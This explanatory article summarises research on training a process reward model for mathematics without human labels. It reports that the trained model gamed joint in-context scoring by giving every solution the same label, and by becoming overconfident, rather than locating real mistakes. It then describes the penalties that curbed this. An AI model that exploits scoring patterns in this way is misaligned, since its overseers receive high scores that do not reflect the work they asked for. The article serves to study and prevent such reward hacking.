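A process reward model judges each step of a solution, not just the final answer. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained one for mathematics without human labels. It learned to guess where the first mistake in a solution was, and a language model scored its guesses.

To score a guess at which step is mistaken, the software writes a plus after each earlier step and a minus after that step. It then adds up the log probabilities that the language model gives to these marks. The researchers placed about 13 marked solutions one after another in the same context, because earlier work had suggested that models judge more reliably when they see several cases together.

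The marks on the earlier solutions then act as examples for the later ones. The researchers found that the score could become very high when all the solutions had the same label, wherever the mistakes really were. This happened both when every solution was marked as going wrong at the first step and when every solution was marked as having no mistakes.

To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that the language model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a minus after a correct first step. After a dozen solutions with a minus in that place, the probability might rise to 0.9, which raises its logarithm from −2.30 to −0.11. An accurate guess that needs six marks, each with a probability of 0.8, scores 6 × ln 0.8 = −1.34. Repeating the wrong label therefore scores higher than finding the real mistake.

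The fix is to penalize batches in which too many solutions are labelled "wrong at the first step" or "no mistakes". Each solution has a weight, which is slightly larger for longer solutions. The penalty applies only when solutions with these two labels make up more than 75 percent of the batch's total weight, and it grows with the excess. Other limits gave similar results. The penalty prevents the worst collapse, but earlier labels can still influence later ones in batches below the limit.

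A second safeguard rewards the model for keeping some uncertainty in its guesses. When this reward was too small, the model soon became almost certain of every guess and reached the highest joint scores. Gadetsky and colleagues warn that such a model may have learned to exploit patterns in the scoring instead of finding mistakes.

With both safeguards, the trained model was better at finding the first mistake in a solution than the original language model scoring each solution separately. Its F1 score, which here combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, was 8.5 to 13.3 points higher on four sets of problems. The researchers credit joint scoring, but the original model had no additional training, so a model trained to score solutions separately would be a fairer comparison.

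The trained model reads each solution on its own, so no other solution can affect its judgment when it is in use.
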